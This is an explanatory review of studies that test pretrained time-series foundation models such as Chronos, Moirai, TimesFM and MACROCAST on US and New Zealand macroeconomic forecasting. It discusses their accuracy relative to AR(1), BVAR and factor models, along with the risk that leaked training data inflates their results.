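In training, the computer cuts a series at some date, has the network forecast the values after the cut from those before it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this with many series and many dates. The network's weights are already set when it receives Canadian output, so it needs the 160 observations only to identify which of the patterns it has learned fits best.

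Developers first have to put series with different units into a common form. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) describes the main methods. Several models rescale each series and group neighbouring values into short blocks, which they process much as a language model processes words. The first version of Amazon's Chronos instead sorts the values into numbered bins and predicts the next bin. If the bins are one percentage point wide and start at zero, growth rates of 1.2%, 2.7% and 2.1% fall into bins 2, 3 and 3.

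Pretraining can improve forecasts even if every relationship is linear. Suppose we estimate from a short series that half of a shock persists into the next month, but the typical figure in thousands of similar series is 70 per cent. If both pieces of evidence are equally precise, the best estimate is 60 per cent. A pretrained network can learn to combine the evidence in this way, but a Bayesian linear model does so too, so a gain from pretraining is not evidence of nonlinear relationships.

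Other series are much less useful for learning an asymmetric response to interest rates, since data on road traffic, for example, contain no information about how tight money affects output. Many of the models also forecast each series only from its own past, so they don't use interest rates to forecast output. They could still learn that a series like unemployment tends to rise fast and fall slowly.

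### Six pretrained models and 120 US series

Carriero and colleagues tested six foundation models from early 2024 on 120 monthly series from FRED-MD. They made zero-shot forecasts for January 1985 to December 2019 and divided each model's RMSE by that of an AR(1), an autoregression with a single lag.

They also included two strong linear models. The factor model adds the main common movement of all the series to an autoregression. The Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) forecasts every series from six past values of each of the 120, and pulls its weights towards those of a much simpler model to limit overfitting.

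A revision of August 2026 added the newer Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0. The table gives the median relative RMSE across the series, and the last column gives each model's result on its worst series one month ahead. The ordinary network uses 12 past values of the series and has no pretraining.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
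| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| Ordinary network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.910 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
| Moirai (large) | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 0.997 | 1.002 | 1.009 | 7.271 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.101 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 1.068 |

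Of the original six, only Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM were competitive with the AR(1). Carriero and colleagues judged these three about as accurate as the linear models, or slightly worse. That slightly understates the accuracy of Chronos, whose median error was lower than both linear models' at every horizon, though by about 1 per cent at most. Chronos-2 led by 2 to 3 per cent. Carriero and colleagues tested statistical significance only against the AR(1), so even this lead could be due to chance.

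Chronos and the ordinary network both use only a series' own past. Chronos had the lower median error at every horizon and avoided the ordinary network's very large errors, which suggests that pretraining makes up for some of the missing data.

The largest gains over the AR(1) often reflect how simple that benchmark is. Hourly earnings, for example, enter as the monthly change in their growth rate. If the growth rate is a constant plus independent noise with variance σ², the best AR(1) for its changes has an error variance of 1.5σ². A linear model with many lags can get close to σ², which makes its RMSE nearly 18 per cent lower. In the actual data, Moirai and TimesFM cut the one-month error for hourly earnings in goods-producing industries by 23 and 22 per cent, and the linear factor model also cut it by 22 per cent.

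Carriero and colleagues also had pretrained models forecast the BVAR's errors and added these forecasts to the BVAR's own. With TimesFM, this lowered the median at three months from 0.970 to 0.956 but made no difference at twelve months. They attribute the improvement to nonlinear patterns that the BVAR misses, but they do not report a linear autoregression fitted to the same errors, which would have tested this explanation.

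Their other evidence is that the two kinds of model make almost unrelated errors when forecasting one month ahead. They calculated a correlation of 0.07 between the BVAR and TimesFM, but it compares relative RMSEs across series. It therefore shows that the two models do well on different series, not that they make their mistakes in different months.

### Forecasts that may be memories

A test on past data is fair only if the model has had no access to what happened next. Developers trained the 2024 models on data up to about that year, so a "forecast" for 2008 comes from a network that may have learned from 2009 data. This problem is called leakage. The training data may contain the test series itself, series that moved with it (such as building permits for a test on housing starts), or revised figures that no forecaster had at the time.

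Even a little leakage can make a network look noticeably more accurate. Suppose a network is as accurate as the AR(1), except that in one month out of ten it reproduces the outcome from its training data. Its MSE would be 10 per cent lower than the AR(1)'s and its RMSE 5 per cent lower, about as much as Chronos-2 gained one month ahead.

Moirai, Lag-Llama and a third model, TTM, had much of FRED-MD in their training data, but that alone doesn't guarantee good forecasts. For housing series a year ahead, Moirai's median relative RMSE was 0.87, about the same as the BVAR's 0.86. TimesFM scored 0.56 and forecast the collapse in housing starts after 2007 almost perfectly. Its listed training data omit FRED-MD but include Google searches and Wikipedia page views, so related series may have given it information about the crash.

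Carriero and colleagues could not retrain the models on older data, so they gave the linear models the same kind of advantage. When they refitted the BVAR and the factor model to data up to the end of 2022 and repeated the test, both clearly beat the pretrained models. Hindsight can therefore easily outweigh the differences in the table, but the experiment does not measure how much the pretrained models benefited from it. The BVAR fits its 721 weights per series directly to FRED-MD, whereas FRED-MD is only a tiny part of a foundation model's training data.

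### New Zealand's suspiciously good forecasts

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, report much larger gains. They forecast annual growth one quarter ahead for New Zealand's GDP and three sectors from 1999 to 2024, using only each series' own past values. Moirai's errors were roughly half those of the simple benchmarks. Chronos had smaller gains, none of them significant against ARIMA at the 5 per cent level. TimeGPT was no better than ARIMA overall.

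Moirai's results are hard to believe as forecasts. In 2020–2022, ARIMA's RMSE for goods-producing industries was 11.0 percentage points, while the middle-sized Moirai's was 3.8. Past output gives no indication that a lockdown is coming. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included these series, and they took no steps against such leakage.

Leakage may not be the whole explanation, though. From 2023 to late 2024, Moirai's error for the same industries was still 69 per cent below that of a no-change forecast, and a model from 2024 is very unlikely to have trained on the last of those quarters. Misaligned dates that gave the network the quarter it was supposed to forecast would produce the same pattern.

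They also compared Moirai with two models from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, using quarterly GDP growth from 2009 to early 2019. Moirai's RMSE was 0.27, compared with 0.49 for the bank's method that combines decision trees and 0.63 for its factor model. They conclude that Moirai performs on a par with the bank's models because the differences are not significant. But the significance tests compare each model with ARIMA, so the tests cannot support that conclusion. In the US data, however, Moirai forecast output and income one month ahead slightly less accurately than both linear models.

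### A model with no access to the future

Keeping real data out of pretraining altogether is the best protection against leakage. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) trained a small network of about one million weights on roughly ten million artificial series that contained trends, cycles, sudden breaks and other patterns. They then fine-tuned it each month using only the figures available at that date.

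A single month's data set is too small for fine-tuning, so they used it to generate 2,100 artificial ones. They simulated 1,200 from linear models fitted to the real data and made the other 900 by joining randomly chosen blocks of those data, each two to eight years long. Fine-tuning takes about nine minutes each month. The training uses no future figures, but the design still involves some hindsight, because other researchers chose the types of artificial series long after the test period began.

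The test covers 123 US series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table again shows median RMSE relative to an AR(1).

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
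| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST's gains are small but reliable. It beat the AR(1) on 86 per cent of the series one month ahead and on about 75 per cent a year ahead, where the BVAR did so on only 17 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that pretraining helps with economic data.

Three months ahead, Chronos-2 led the AR(1) by 6 per cent in the earlier test but by less than 1 per cent here. The later period may have been harder, and first-published figures make both forecasting and recall more difficult. The main exception is housing, where Chronos-2 cut the error a year ahead by 24 per cent and MACROCAST cut it by 8 per cent. The difference between the two models could come from leakage or from Chronos-2's larger size and broader training.

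The linear models were weaker than they could have been. For the federal funds rate one month ahead, the BVAR's relative RMSE was 1.56, compared with 0.85 in the earlier study. The studies cover different periods, but the earlier BVAR also used the level of the rate, while this one used a version transformed to remove its persistence. The estimation samples for the linear models also seem to include the extreme months of 2020, which could have distorted their later forecasts.

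Results vary a lot between series. One month ahead, MACROCAST's error was 13 per cent below the BVAR's for payroll employment, but the BVAR's error was 15 per cent below MACROCAST's for unemployment. For industrial production, MACROCAST was never more than 3 per cent better than the AR(1) at horizons from one month to a year.

### Other tests of newer models

*Chronos-2* (2026) includes a test on the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. Forecasting each component from its own past, the model did about as well as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. It did significantly better when it could also use the other components. This suggests that the extra information helped, but exponential smoothing did not have it, so the comparison is weak evidence about nonlinearity. Most of the test period also came before the model's release in 2025, so some test data may have leaked into its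 training. The training data are largely artificial, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Guerron-Quintana and co-authors compared Chronos-2 with BVARs on FRED-MD data. According to Carriero and colleagues, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. Fine-tuning it on a short macroeconomic sample made most of the forecasts worse, apparently through overfitting, so data are again too scarce when a large network has to adapt to the economy. The study did not rule out leakage.

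### No evidence yet of a learned asymmetry

MACROCAST's advantage over the AR(1) was largest around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, while in calm expansions the AR(1) was hard to beat. Carriero and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with nonlinear behaviour in turbulent periods. But forecasts from an autoregression with one lag are slow to reflect a long decline, so a linear model with more lags might also have gained in the same months. Carriero and colleagues do not show how MACROCAST's lead over the BVAR changed over time.

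MACROCAST's training also included little that would lead it to treat rises and falls differently. Pretraining turned some of the artificial series upside down, so a pattern of fast rises and slow falls could also appear as fast falls and slow rises. The linear models used for fine-tuning respond equally to positive and negative shocks. Only the blocks of real data could have taught the network an asymmetry typical of the US economy, although it might also detect one in the history of the series it is forecasting.

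Jetwiriyanon and colleagues write that Moirai regained its lead after the pandemic by "capturing residual asymmetries that persist after the shock". They did not test this explanation, and Moirai had no interest rates or other predictors as inputs.

With a model that accepts several series, a researcher could easily test for asymmetry directly by raising the path of interest rates by one point, lowering it by one point, and comparing the changes in forecast output. BISTRO, a version of Moirai that the Bank for International Settlements fine-tuned on macroeconomic data, suits this test because users can specify the future path of some variables, as *Conditional Neural SDEs for Financial Time-Series Generation* (2026) describes. The two studies by Carriero and colleagues and the New Zealand study do not include such a test, and none of them shows that a pretrained model learned an asymmetric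 response.
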